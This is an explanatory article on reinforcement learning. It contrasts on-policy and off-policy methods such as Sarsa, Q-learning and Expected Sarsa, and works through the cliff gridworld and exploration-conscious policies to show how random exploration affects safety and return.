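# Exploration, safety and the choice between on-policy and off-policy reinforcement learning

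## What do on-policy and off-policy mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. It is not told which action is right, so it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of these do harm, such as making a robot fall or a drone hit a wall.

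How much harm occurs during learning depends partly on whose behaviour the agent is learning about. An on-policy method learns the value of what the agent does, including its experiments. An off-policy method learns about one way of acting from actions produced by another. This covers two different arrangements, one that can make an agent reckless while it learns and another that can let it avoid dangerous trials altogether.

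Suppose a warehouse robot carries parts from a loading dock to a workbench. It can take a walled corridor, which is 20 steps long, or a 10-step route past an open stairwell, where eight of the steps are right beside the drop. The robot has used the corridor for months and has hardly any experience of the stairwell route.

### The decision problem

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, frame this kind of problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state (here, the robot's square on the floor plan) and picks an action (north, south, east or west). The environment then produces a reward, a single number, and a new state. "Markov" means that the state must carry enough information that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If the floor by the stairwell is sometimes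 wet and a wet floor makes the wheels slip, the state has to include whether the floor is wet. Otherwise the robot will average over wet and dry days, and its estimates will be accurate for neither.

Let each ordinary step bring a reward of −1, and let a fall bring −100 and end the trip. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

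$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a fall on the tenth step from now counts as about 39 instead of 100. Deliveries end, so the robot doesn't need discounting (γ = 1), and the return of a trip without a fall is minus the number of steps. That is −20 by the corridor and −10 past the stairwell.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The action value of a policy π,

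$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,],$$

is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The last few words of that definition carry most of the argument about on-policy and off-policy learning. A first step towards the stairwell is worth one amount if a steady policy takes over afterwards, and another amount if an erratic one does. The agent starts without knowing these values, so it keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action and revises it as rewards come in.

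### Why the agent has to explore

A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, but each reward gives it information only about the action it took. Suppose the robot's single early trip past the stairwell ended in a fall. Its estimate for that route is now slightly below −100 and its estimate for the corridor is −20, so a greedy robot will always use the corridor, regardless of the stairwell route's true value.

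Sutton and Barto measured how often a greedy agent settles on an inferior action. They generated 2,000 random problems, each with a single state and ten actions of unknown average reward, and let several agents make 1,000 choices in each. The greedy agent found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first samples of the best action were disappointing and it never tried that action again. Its average reward was about 1 per step, compared with a best possible average of about 1.55.

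The simplest remedy is ε-greedy choice. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the top-rated action, and with probability ε (the exploration rate) it picks uniformly at random from all its actions, including the top-rated one. If there are |A| actions, the top-rated action therefore has probability 1 − ε + ε/|A|, and every other action has probability ε/|A|. For the robot, with four actions and ε = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.925 for the top-rated action and 0.025 for each of the other three.

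This worked much better on the ten-action problems. The agent with ε = 0.1 usually found the best action early, but it never chose that action more than 91% of the time because it kept choosing some actions at random after there was little left to learn. An agent with ε = 0.01 improved more slowly but would eventually have overtaken it.

The random draw also doesn't depend on the estimates, so it is as likely to pick an action that has gone terribly in the past as one that is untested. In the corridor, a bad draw makes the robot bump into the wall. Beside the stairwell, one of the four actions is a step over the edge, so the robot has a 2.5% chance of falling on each of the eight steps there. Its chance of falling at some point during the eight steps is 1 − 0.975⁸, or about 18%.

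| | Corridor | Past the stairwell |
|---|---|---|
| Return with no random actions | −20 | −10 |
| Expected return at ε = 0.1 | about −22 | about −27 |
| Chance of a fall per trip at ε = 0.1 | 0 | about 18% |

(The returns at ε = 0.1 are rough. In the corridor the robot makes net progress of about 0.9 squares per step, hence 22 steps for 20 squares. The stairwell figure leaves out time lost to random moves other than falls, which would make it slightly worse.)

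The stairwell is therefore the better route for a robot that never acts at random, but the worse one for a robot that acts at random a tenth of the time. Both sets of figures are correct, but they are the values of two different policies.

### Behaviour policy and target policy

The behaviour policy is the one that chose the actions in the data. The target policy is the one the agent is evaluating or improving. A method is on-policy if the two are the same and off-policy if they differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines off-policy by this difference alone, whatever the reason for it. There are two common reasons.

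After each step, the agent updates its estimate for the action it just took, using the reward plus an estimate of the new state's value. That value depends on what the agent does next. Sarsa uses the action that the agent's ε-greedy policy actually takes next, exploratory or not. Q-learning uses the top-rated action whatever the agent does next, so its update assumes no exploration. *Learning to Play* (2026) argues that using the top-rated action can be more efficient, because an inferior exploratory action then doesn't lower the estimate for the action before it. When the agent doesn't explore, the two updates are the same.

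Sutton and Barto describe the on-policy approach as a compromise because it learns values for a near-optimal policy that still explores, rather than for the optimal policy. For the robot, this compromise makes falls less likely. If its updates leave out exploration, its estimates will approach −10 for the stairwell and −20 for the corridor. It will head for the stairwell while still choosing a random action on a tenth of its steps, and will fall on roughly 18 trips in 100. If its updates include exploration, its estimates will approach −27 for the stairwell and −22 for the corridor, and it will mostly stay in the corridor.

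**The data come from an older or different policy.** Here the gap between the two policies comes from the source of the data rather than from randomness in the agent's own choices. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that Q-learning can use transitions from any source, including older versions of the agent's policy and logs from an existing system that does not learn. Sutton and Barto add conventional controllers and human experts. Many agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, so that they can learn from each one many times. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) defines an on-policy algorithm, by contrast, as one that can train only on experience from the current policy, which means clearing out the data after every update. The policy also has to keep some randomness, since it must do its own exploring.

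Suppose the warehouse has a year of records of human drivers taking carts past the stairwell. The robot can estimate the value of that route from the records without taking any random steps of its own beside the drop. But the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking any action that the target policy might take, which Sutton and Barto call the assumption of coverage. If the drivers always used the corridor, their records contain nothing about the stairwell, and the robot can't use them to estimate the value of that route. The more cautious the policy that collected the data, the fewer alternatives the data cover. Off-policy methods also tend to have higher variance and to converge more slowly, because their data come from a different policy.

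Leaving exploration out of the updates and learning from data that another policy generated are independent choices. An agent can leave exploration out of its updates while learning only from its own latest steps. It can also use old logs to learn about a policy that still takes random actions a tenth of the time. Q-learning with a replay buffer leaves exploration out and also learns from old data, which is probably one reason people confuse the two choices. They need separate treatment because they affect safety differently. Leaving out exploration makes the agent's estimates too optimistic about what will happen while it is still exploring. Using somebody else's data can replace dangerous trials, provided that the data cover the actions in question.

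### What a designer may want

A designer may prioritize a high online return (the reward the agent collects while it is still learning, exploration included), a good final policy (the one that remains once learning is over and exploration is off), or few harmful events during learning. In many problems, an agent that does well on one of these aims also does well on the others, but this isn't true in the warehouse.

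The best final policy goes past the stairwell, for a reward of −10 a trip. The robot can only learn this from its own ε-greedy trials by taking that route while it still sometimes acts at random. Suppose it needs 200 such trips. Their total reward is about 1,000 lower than that of 200 corridor trips at the same exploration rate. Once exploration is off, the stairwell route saves ten steps per delivery, so the robot makes up the difference in about 100 deliveries. Over a long enough working life, it collects more reward by learning this route, even though it falls down the stairwell about 37 times in the process.

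At ε = 0.1, the robot with the highest online return and the robot with the fewest falls both stay in the corridor, but only because the penalty for a fall is large enough. If the designer had set the penalty at 30 instead of 100, the stairwell route would return about −14 even with exploration, against −22 for the corridor. A robot that maximised online return would then go past the stairwell every time, and it would fall exactly as often as it would on that route with a penalty of 100. The two routes have equal returns at a penalty of a little over 70. An agent that learns on-policy takes its exploration into account, but it avoids harm only as far as the reward penalises harm.

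Maximising expected return does not by itself account for the safety of intermediate decisions or the risks of exploration, as *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes, and research on safe reinforcement learning starts from this gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly, which it considers unacceptable however good the result. The textbook argues against treating safety as one more term in the reward because a violation may be rare but catastrophic, may be unacceptable even during training, and may be impossible to represent with a smooth numerical penalty. Many methods therefore measure harm separately from reward and limit it.

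"Safe" here means avoiding large losses or harms that the designer has stated, such as a fall. This definition does not specify when the agent must avoid them, so a robot could have a disastrous training period and still end up with a safe policy. Steady safe performance is stricter because it requires the agent to avoid these losses and harms throughout learning, including early on, when its estimates are worst. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) likewise defines the field's goal as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment.

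In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) aim directly at that standard for an agent that is unsure how its actions will affect the world. Their algorithm draws a finite set of candidate models of those effects and enforces the safety constraints under all of them jointly, from the start of learning. It explored safely and efficiently in simulation and on real robot hardware. They also prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability, under regularity conditions that a designer would still have to check for their machine.

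## Why does Sarsa avoid the cliff edge while Q-learning follows it?

Sarsa and Q-learning can settle on different routes in the same task, even with the same exploration rate, because their updates differ in one term. Sutton and Barto's textbook shows this on a small grid with a cliff along one side. The grid is simple enough that readers can check most of the result by hand.

### The three updates

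Sarsa, Q-learning and a close relative called Expected Sarsa all keep a table of estimates Q(s,a) and correct one entry after each step. The agent takes action A_t in state S_t, receives the reward R_{t+1} and arrives in state S_{t+1}. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \eta\,[\,\text{target} - Q(S_t,A_t)\,]$$

The step size η lies between 0 and 1. At η = 0.5 the estimate moves halfway to the target, and at η = 1 the target replaces it. The target is the reward plus the discounted estimate of what the next state is worth. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. The three methods differ only in how they value the next state:

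| Method | Target | Next action assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | $R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1})$ | the one the agent has just drawn, exploratory or not |
| Expected Sarsa | $R_{t+1} + \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid S_{t+1})\, Q(S_{t+1}, a)$ | an average over all actions, using the policy's probabilities as weights |
| Q-learning | $R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a)$ | the top-rated one |

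Q-learning comes from Watkins's PhD thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), which also sketches a proof that its estimates converge. Rummery and Niranjan (1994) proposed Sarsa under the name Modified Connectionist Q-Learning. They were training neural networks to steer a simulated robot past obstacles and found the new rule more robust than the standard Q-learning update, though safety wasn't their reason for proposing it. Sutton introduced the name Sarsa in 1996. It stands for the state, action, reward, state and action that the update uses.

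George John described Expected Sarsa in 1994. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*, van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues (2009) proved that it converges under the same conditions as Sarsa. The method is on-policy if it weights each next action's value by the probability that the agent will take that action. If it uses the greedy policy's probabilities instead, all the weight falls on the top-rated action and the update becomes Q-learning. Q-learning and on-policy Expected Sarsa therefore differ only in whether the target accounts for the agent's exploration.

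### The cliff task

The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are the cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each step brings a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff brings −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, so it can include several falls. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and Sarsa and Q-learning both choose actions ε-greedily with ε = 0.1.

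The shortest route is one step up, eleven to the right along the edge, and one down. These 13 steps give a return of −13. Q-learning soon learns the values of this route, while Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid.

Sutton and Barto plot the sum of rewards in each episode over 500 episodes. Both curves climb steeply from the bottom of the graph, at −100. Sarsa then levels off at about −25 per episode and Q-learning at about −50, though these are rough readings from the graph. They may also rest on little data. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) reproduce an earlier version of the figure, and according to its caption the curves come from a single run, smoothed. The gap is still far too large to be an accident of one run, as the arithmetic below shows.

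Other versions of the task show the same pattern. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) uses a grid ten columns wide, with a reward of +50 at the goal and a fall that ends the episode. At ε = 0.3, Q-learning learned to move right along the edge, while Sarsa learned to stay away from it. The University of British Columbia's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021) uses a smaller grid with a single −100 cell near one of two routes. A Sarsa agent that took its top-rated action 80% of the time chose the other route.

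### One update beside the drop

Suppose the agent has just stepped right along the edge, from the first cell above the cliff to the second. Its estimates for the second cell are:

- right: −10
- up: −12
- left: −12
- down: −113

These are the correct values for an agent that never explores. The goal is ten steps away, a step up or left adds two steps to the route, and a step down brings a penalty of 100 and leaves the agent 13 steps from the goal.

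Q-learning uses only the best of the four, so its target is −1 − 10 = −11. Expected Sarsa uses all of them, weighted by their ε-greedy probabilities (0.925 for "right" and 0.025 for each of the others), which gives

$$-1 + 0.925(-10) + 0.025(-12 - 12 - 113) \approx -13.7$$

The difference of 2.7 comes almost entirely from the 2.5% chance that the agent's next action is a step over the edge. This chance doesn't affect the target in Q-learning, however often the agent falls. A fall lowers the estimate for "down" in the cell where it happened, but "down" is never the best action there, so the maximum excludes it and the lower value doesn't affect other estimates.

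Under Expected Sarsa, the 2.7 reduction in the first cell's estimate also lowers the estimate for the step before it, and every other cell above the cliff adds a similar reduction. After enough episodes, the estimate at the start of the edge route includes the reductions from all the cells along it, and the agent's top-rated action changes to one that leads away from the cliff.

Sarsa samples the next action, so its target here is −11 if the agent draws "right", −13 if it draws "up" or "left", and −114 if it draws "down". The target has the same mean, −13.7, but a standard deviation of about 16.

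### A whole crossing

Sutton and Barto report which routes the agents learn but don't calculate what each route is worth to an agent that explores. The figures in this part are calculated from the rules of the task and are not published results.

On the edge route, the agent takes 11 steps from cells where one of the four actions leads into the cliff. Ten of these cells are directly above the cliff, and the other is the start, where moving right leads over the edge. With a 2.5% chance of a fall at each of these steps, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975¹¹, or about 24%.

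A route one row higher takes 15 steps, and a route along the top row takes 17. On both routes, a single random move can send the agent off the cliff only at the start, although two or more unlucky moves can still make it fall from the higher rows.

| Route | Steps | Exposed steps | Return at ε = 0 | Expected return at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | 11 | −13 | about −50 |
| One row up | 15 | 1 | −15 | about −21 |
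| Top row | 17 | 1 | −17 | about −22 |

If 24% of attempts along the edge end in a fall, the agent falls about 0.32 times for each crossing it completes (0.24 divided by 0.76). Each fall gives a reward of −100 and loses about six steps of progress, so falls contribute about −34 to the edge figure. Random moves in the wrong direction lengthen the route from 13 steps to about 14, which brings the total to −48. These moves also keep the agent beside the drop for longer, which lowers the total to roughly −50, close to the Q-learning curve.

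So two extra steps save the agent nearly 30 points per crossing. How little would it have to explore before the detour stopped paying? The edge route has ten more exposed steps than the route above it, each with a chance ε/4 of a fall that costs about 106. The two routes break even when

$$10 \times \frac{\varepsilon}{4} \times 106 \approx 2$$

or at ε ≈ 0.0075. An agent that acts at random on fewer than about 0.75% of its steps does better on the edge, and a Sarsa agent with accurate estimates would go there too. At the more usual rates of 1% to 10%, it wouldn't.

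The arithmetic also implies that Q-learning's rewards during training can get worse as its estimates get better. Van Seijen and colleagues used this to explain one of their results on the cliff task. Early in training, Q-learning finds routes that run some distance from the edge. As it removes the unnecessary steps one by one, its route moves closer to the edge, where exploratory moves are more likely to make it fall.

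### Sarsa's route and the variance of its updates

At ε = 0.1, the best route is along the row below the top, which beats the next best by about one point. An agent on this route slips down to the edge row in roughly one crossing in four, and usually climbs straight back. The top row avoids most of these slips, but its two extra steps reduce the return more than the slips do. The top row becomes better only once ε reaches very roughly 0.15.

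Sutton and Barto's drawing shows Sarsa's route in the top row of the grid. If Sarsa maximises expected return under its own policy, its route should be one row lower.

The likely reason is noise in the estimates. *Numerical Computing with Python* includes code for the same task with a step size of 0.5, which is large. In the update worked out above, if the estimate is at its correct value of −13.7 and the agent draws "down" as its next action, the target is −114 and the estimate drops to about −64 in one update. It then takes four or five ordinary visits to recover. Whenever the agent slips, some of this error spreads to estimates in the row above, and a temporary error of more than a point is enough to make the top row look better.

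Estimates that are too low also last longer. Once the agent has moved to the top row, it seldom visits the cells below, so it has few chances to correct their values. It corrects estimates that are too high sooner because they lead it to visit those cells. Sarsa's extra caution here is probably due to noise from a large step size and only 500 episodes, and the same noise may explain why its curve levels off nearer −25 than −21.

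Expected Sarsa removes this source of noise by computing the average over next actions directly, whereas Sarsa approximates it from many samples. Van Seijen and colleagues showed that in the cliff task, where each action has a fixed result, the Expected Sarsa update has zero variance, which allows a step size of 1. If transitions are random, the update still has some variance, but less than Sarsa's.

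They compared the three methods at ε = 0.1 over a range of step sizes η, averaging the return over the first 100 episodes in 50,000 runs and over the first 100,000 episodes in 10 runs. Expected Sarsa had the highest return over the first 100 episodes, and did best with η = 1. Over 100,000 episodes, its return didn't depend on the step size. Sarsa came close to that return only at η = 0.1, where it learned slowly. At large step sizes Sarsa's estimates diverged, and its average return was worse over 100,000 episodes than over the first 100.

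Expected Sarsa sums over all the actions at each step. With four actions this takes very little extra computation, and Sutton and Barto suggest that, apart from this, the method may completely dominate Sarsa and Q-learning. Its lower variance also helps an agent that has to act while it learns, because with fewer large errors in its estimates, the agent takes a bad route in fewer episodes.

### Is Sarsa averse to risk?

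Sarsa estimates expected return, so two actions with the same average return get the same value however widely their outcomes vary. Its update therefore doesn't penalise risk, although its route on the cliff looks cautious and people often describe the algorithm as risk-averse.

Suppose one action always returns −20, and another returns −5 with probability 0.9 and −140 with probability 0.1. The second has a higher expected return, −18.5, so a Sarsa agent with accurate estimates will prefer it despite the one-in-ten chance of a large loss. For the agent to prefer the first action, its objective would need to include some measure of risk, as it does in some methods for limiting harm.

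Sarsa avoids the edge because −21 is better than −50. It would follow the edge if there were no exploration or if the penalty for a fall were small enough, just as the warehouse robot would take the stairwell route.

In Sutton and Barto's windy gridworld, another task in the same chapter, Sarsa learned the shortest route while exploring at the same rate as in the cliff task. A crosswind pushes the agent upward in the middle columns, each step gives a reward of −1, and there is no cliff. Sarsa's greedy policy became optimal within 8,000 time steps, though its episodes averaged about 17 steps instead of the minimum 15 because it was still exploring. A random action there adds a step or two, and no route is much more dangerous than the others, so counting exploration lowered the values without changing which route was best.

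For the same reason, Sarsa's lower estimates don't necessarily mean it has learned less. The British Columbia lecture calls the safer route "non-optimal" because of its lower Q-values, but the route is non-optimal only for an agent that never explores.

### Randomness in the environment

Q-learning accounts for danger from the environment just as Sarsa does. It leaves out only the randomness of the agent's own exploratory choices, so the common conclusion that it ignores danger in general is mistaken.

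Suppose the agent does not explore on the edge, but wind blows it over on 2.5% of its steps there, whichever action it chose. When this happens after a step to the right, the agent receives −100 and returns to the start, and that reward goes directly into the estimate for "right". Q-learning's target takes the maximum only over the agent's choices in the next state, after the wind has acted, so the maximum does not remove the penalty. The estimate for moving right along the edge will therefore fall to its true average, which includes the effect of the wind.

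If wind rather than exploration caused the falls, Q-learning and Sarsa would both take the detour, which adds two steps. With a 2.5% chance of a gust in each of ten cells and a loss of about 106 points per fall, the expected return of the edge route drops by roughly 27 points. The detour is better at any gust probability above about 0.2% per step.

It therefore matters where a designer draws the boundary between agent and environment. A robot might go over a drop because its wheels slipped or because its software drew a random action, and the two accidents may look the same to a bystander. Slipping is part of the environment, so both methods will keep the robot away from a drop where slipping is dangerous. If the danger comes from random actions, only a method that counts exploration, such as Sarsa, will keep the robot away.

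The equality holds for accurate estimates, but taking the maximum of noisy ones introduces an error, because the highest is usually too high. Sutton and Barto demonstrate this with a choice between stopping for a reward of 0 and moving on to a state with many actions, each with an average reward of −0.1, so moving on is always a mistake. Q-learning at ε = 0.1 chose moving on more often than stopping at first, and even in the long run chose it about 5 percentage points more often than it should have. Double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it, seemed to remove the harm. Sarsa can also overestimate, since its ε-greedy policy favours the action with the highest estimate, but a designer who relies on Q-learning to detect random hazards should expect some overestimates while data are scarce.

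### Turning exploration off after training

If training stops and the agent then always takes the action it rates highest, Q-learning does better on the cliff. Its route returns −13 every time, without a fall, while Sarsa returns −17 if it has settled on the top row. Jensen notes that researchers frequently train Q-learning agents with an ε-greedy policy and evaluate them with ε = 0. Reporting only this evaluation would reverse the ranking shown by the training curves.

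As in the warehouse, the better final policy makes up for its training losses only if it is used for long enough. The graph shows Q-learning earning about 25 points less per episode than Sarsa during training, or about 12,500 less over 500 episodes. After training it earns 4 points more per crossing, so it makes up the loss after about 3,000 crossings. If Sarsa had learned the better path, one row below the top, the difference would be 2 points and Q-learning would need over 6,000 crossings. This doesn't matter in a simulator, where falls do no harm outside the program, and a designer can simply choose the better final policy.

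The choice between Sarsa and Q-learning matters less if the agent gradually explores less during training, because both methods then converge to the optimal policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action often enough.

The cliff task also makes exploration look less useful than it generally is. Jensen ran Q-learning on his version with ε = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the agent that never acted at random (ε = 0) did best. There was only one rewarding place to find, so random actions mostly caused falls. He then removed the cliff and set two goals, worth 20 and 50. Some random exploration could now make the agent more likely to find the larger reward instead of settling for the smaller one, although the effect was less robust at low step sizes.

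## What does an agent gain by allowing for its own exploration?

Sarsa stays away from the cliff edge because its estimates include the agent's random actions. A designer can also build exploration into the learning objective by looking for the policy that collects the most reward when a fixed share of actions is exploratory. This is called an exploration-conscious policy. It should collect more reward during learning, and do less harm if the reward penalises harm heavily enough. However, it may be too cautious once exploration is turned off.

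### Early versions of the idea

Exploration can change which action is best. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, credit this observation to John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, and to Sutton and Barto. Their example has three states and two actions, left and right, with γ = 0.9. In one state, going right is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9 if the agent never explores. If half its actions are exploratory, left becomes slightly better, at 58.8 against 58.6 for right, because the agent sometimes picks an action in another state that lowers its return.

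Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, had already included this case in a more general theory. They replaced the maximum in Q-learning's update with the best average that a restricted set of policies can achieve, such as the set of all ε-greedy policies. They proved that Q-learning still converges after such a replacement, provided that the replacement never increases the difference between two sets of estimates.

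Singh and colleagues proved a matching result for Sarsa. With a table of estimates, a fixed ε and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, Sarsa converges to the best policy available to an agent with that ε. They also pointed out that because the step sizes must shrink to zero, in the long run the agent keeps taking exploratory actions but can no longer learn anything from them.

### Treating exploration as part of the environment

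Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, give the most complete account. Let π₀ be the exploratory policy, which for ε-greedy choice picks uniformly at random. An agent that follows π with probability 1 − ε and π₀ with probability ε has the mixed policy

$$\pi_\varepsilon(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \varepsilon\,\pi_0(a \mid s)$$

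The exploration-conscious policy is the π whose mixture π_ε has the highest expected return. It generally differs from the policy that would be best without the mixing.

Finding it looks like a new kind of problem, but it reduces to an ordinary one. Shani and colleagues define an altered decision process with the same states and actions, in which the environment does the exploring:

$$r_\varepsilon(s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,r(s,a) + \varepsilon \sum_b \pi_0(b \mid s)\,r(s,b)$$

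$$P_\varepsilon(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \varepsilon \sum_b \pi_0(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,b)$$

Here r(s,a) is the expected reward for an action and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that it leads to state s′. In the cliff example with ε = 0.1, choosing "right" beside the edge now moves the agent right with probability 0.925 and in each other direction with probability 0.025. The expected reward for this choice is 0.975 × (−1) + 0.025 × (−100), or about −3.5, compared with −1 in the original process.

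Any policy π has the same value in the altered process as its mixture π_ε has in the original. The optimal policy of the altered process is therefore the exploration-conscious policy of the original. Any method that solves ordinary decision processes can find it, even Q-learning, because the agent's random actions are part of the environment's dynamics in the altered process.

In 2000, Singh and colleagues used much the same construction, an "alternate MDP", to prove that Sarsa's final policy is the best one under its exploration rule. Shani and colleagues present theirs as new to the best of their knowledge, but their 2019 paper's larger contribution is what it derives from the construction, including an error bound, a second learning algorithm and a version for continuous actions.

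In continuous time, *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning* (2018) also includes exploration in the dynamics and the reward. But it adds a bonus for randomness, so the optimisation determines how much the agent explores, instead of the amount being fixed beforehand.

### The Expected and Surrogate algorithms

Learning algorithms normally record the action the agent executed, even if it was exploratory. Shani and colleagues also record the action the agent had chosen before the random draw, which gives them two algorithms.

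Their Expected algorithm is on-policy Expected Sarsa with a fixed ε, so it estimates the value of taking an action and behaving ε-greedily afterwards. Shani and colleagues credit John, as well as 1997 work by Littman and colleagues. Outside machine learning, *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026) uses the same weighted average of the values of the best action and a random one to model a consumer who chooses repeatedly between options and knows that their future choices will also be partly random.

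The Surrogate algorithm estimates the value of choosing an action when the agent may execute a different one. In its simplest form, it is Q-learning except that the agent records the action it chose instead of the one it executed. Suppose the agent chooses "right" beside the cliff, but a random draw makes it go down and it falls. Q-learning assigns the −100 reward to "down", which the agent would never have chosen anyway, while the Surrogate algorithm assigns it to "right". After enough visits, the estimated value of choosing "right" beside the cliff includes the falls caused by random moves there.

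If their estimates were exact, the two algorithms would rank the actions in the same order. If the values of executing the four actions are −20, −22, −22 and −125, their average is about −47. At ε = 0.1, the value of choosing the best action is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−47), or about −22.7, and the value of choosing either of the next two is about −24.5. The gap between the best action and the next best shrinks from 2 to 1.8.

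In the simple form, the agent records only its choices, so if it always chooses the top-rated action, it may never record anything about the others. Shani and colleagues could not prove that this form converges. Their full Surrogate algorithm keeps a second table, which it updates as in the Expected algorithm, and uses it to fill in the missing entries. When the agent executes an exploratory action, the full algorithm updates the value of every possible choice in that state, because the same exploratory action could have followed any of them. They proved that the full algorithm converges, but they used the simple form for neural networks.

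Changing ε during training probably causes more trouble for the Surrogate algorithm if the agent has a replay buffer. Each stored transition reflects the exploration rate when it was recorded, so if ε has since fallen, old transitions would describe an environment with more exploration noise than the current one. The Expected algorithm avoids this problem because it stores the executed action and applies the current ε when it computes the target.

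### How much the agent can lose

Allowing for exploration doesn't remove its cost. Shani and colleagues bound how far the exploring agent can fall short of the best policy that never explores:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\varepsilon L}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2(1-\varepsilon)\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

L is the largest expected loss, in any state, from taking one exploratory action and then acting optimally. An agent that explores with probability ε loses at most εL per step on average. Summed over all future steps with discount factor γ, the expected loss is at most εL(1 + γ + γ² + …) = εL/(1 − γ).

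δ is the largest error in the agent's estimates of what states are worth in the altered process. The agent may rate one possible next state δ too high and another δ too low, so its chosen action can be worse than the best by up to 2γδ. It acts on its choice with probability 1 − ε, which explains the remaining factor.

Raising ε increases the first term and reduces the second. The slope of the bound with respect to ε is

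$$\frac{L - 2\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

so the bound falls as ε rises only if L is less than 2γδ. In other words, extra randomness improves the guarantee only if a random action costs less than the agent's own mistakes might.

On the cliff with γ = 0.9, L is about 27, since beside the edge one of the four actions loses about 105 and the others lose little or nothing. On an open floor without a cliff, L is about 1. With an error of δ = 2, the bounds are:

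| Exploration rate ε | Open floor (L = 1) | Cliff (L = 27) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 33.4 | 59.4 |
| 0.3 | 28.2 | 106.2 |

More exploration would improve the bound on the cliff only if δ exceeded 15, which is twice the total discounted penalty for the whole crossing when an agent never explores (about 7.5 at this discount). For errors that large, reducing the step size is a better remedy than taking more random actions beside the cliff.

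The table gives upper limits on the loss, so a lower number doesn't mean the agent actually does better. The calculation also holds δ fixed, whereas in practice the agent reduces δ by exploring. The bound doesn't cover how much data learning takes, and Shani and colleagues say they have not proved that the exploration-conscious problem is easier to solve than the original.

### Exploring less in dangerous places

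The first term of the bound suggests that an agent can explore a lot without much harm if it explores less in states where L(s) is large. If the exploration rate varies by state, εL becomes the largest value of ε(s)L(s) over all states. On the cliff, an agent could explore on 1% of its steps in states where L(s) is 27 and on 27% of its steps in states where L(s) is 1. Both products are 0.27, so the first term is at most 2.7. At a uniform rate of 27%, it would be about 73.

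Shani and colleagues tested this on a modified cliff maze divided by a wall, with a narrow passage joining the two sides. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal on the far side and −1 for falling, which ended the episode. Three cells on the near side gave a tiny reward on every visit, but an agent that collected it forever would receive at most 0.01 in total. The agent needed a lot of exploration to find the goal because the passage was narrow, and after poor results at ε = 0.1 they raised the exploration rate to 0.3. They ran each algorithm 2,000 times.

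At ε = 0.3 the exploration-conscious policy is to stay on the near side and collect the tiny reward. This is optimal for the objective the designer set, because an agent that acts at random on 30% of its steps falls so often on the way to the goal that crossing is worth less than 0.01. But a designer who wanted the agent to reach the goal would find the policy useless, and the agent still wouldn't cross if exploration were turned off afterwards.

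They then lowered ε to 0.1 in the passage and the two states around it, and left it at 0.3 elsewhere. Both exploration-conscious algorithms did better, but Q-learning did not, presumably because its targets leave out exploration whatever the value of ε. But the designers had to know where the danger was. If the agent has to discover the dangerous states itself, nobody can set ε(s) correctly in advance.

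### Turning exploration off after training

*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the common practice of shrinking ε during training and setting it to 0 for evaluation. This may not be safe for a policy tuned to a particular amount of exploration.

Shani and colleagues proved that if an exploration-conscious policy is the exact solution for ε-greedy choice at rate ε, lowering the rate never reduces its return. With exact values, the chosen action in every state is at least as good as the average exploratory action, so replacing some exploratory actions with chosen ones can't reduce the return. On the original cliff, the return of the route one row up rises from about −21 to −15 when exploration is turned off, though the edge route would then be better still.

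The least exploration isn't always the best, though. In a counterexample from the paper's appendix, the agent starts by picking one of two branches. One branch is worth 0.8 whatever it does there. The other pays 1 if it then takes the right action and 0 if it takes the wrong one. Exploration here always means taking the second action, which leads to the risky branch at the start and is the wrong action once there. At ε = 0.25 the risky branch is worth only 0.75, so the exploration-conscious policy heads for the 0.8. With that policy fixed, and leaving out the discount on the first step, the values are:

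- 0.7875 at ε = 0.25
- 0.81 at ε = 0.1
- 0.80 at ε = 0

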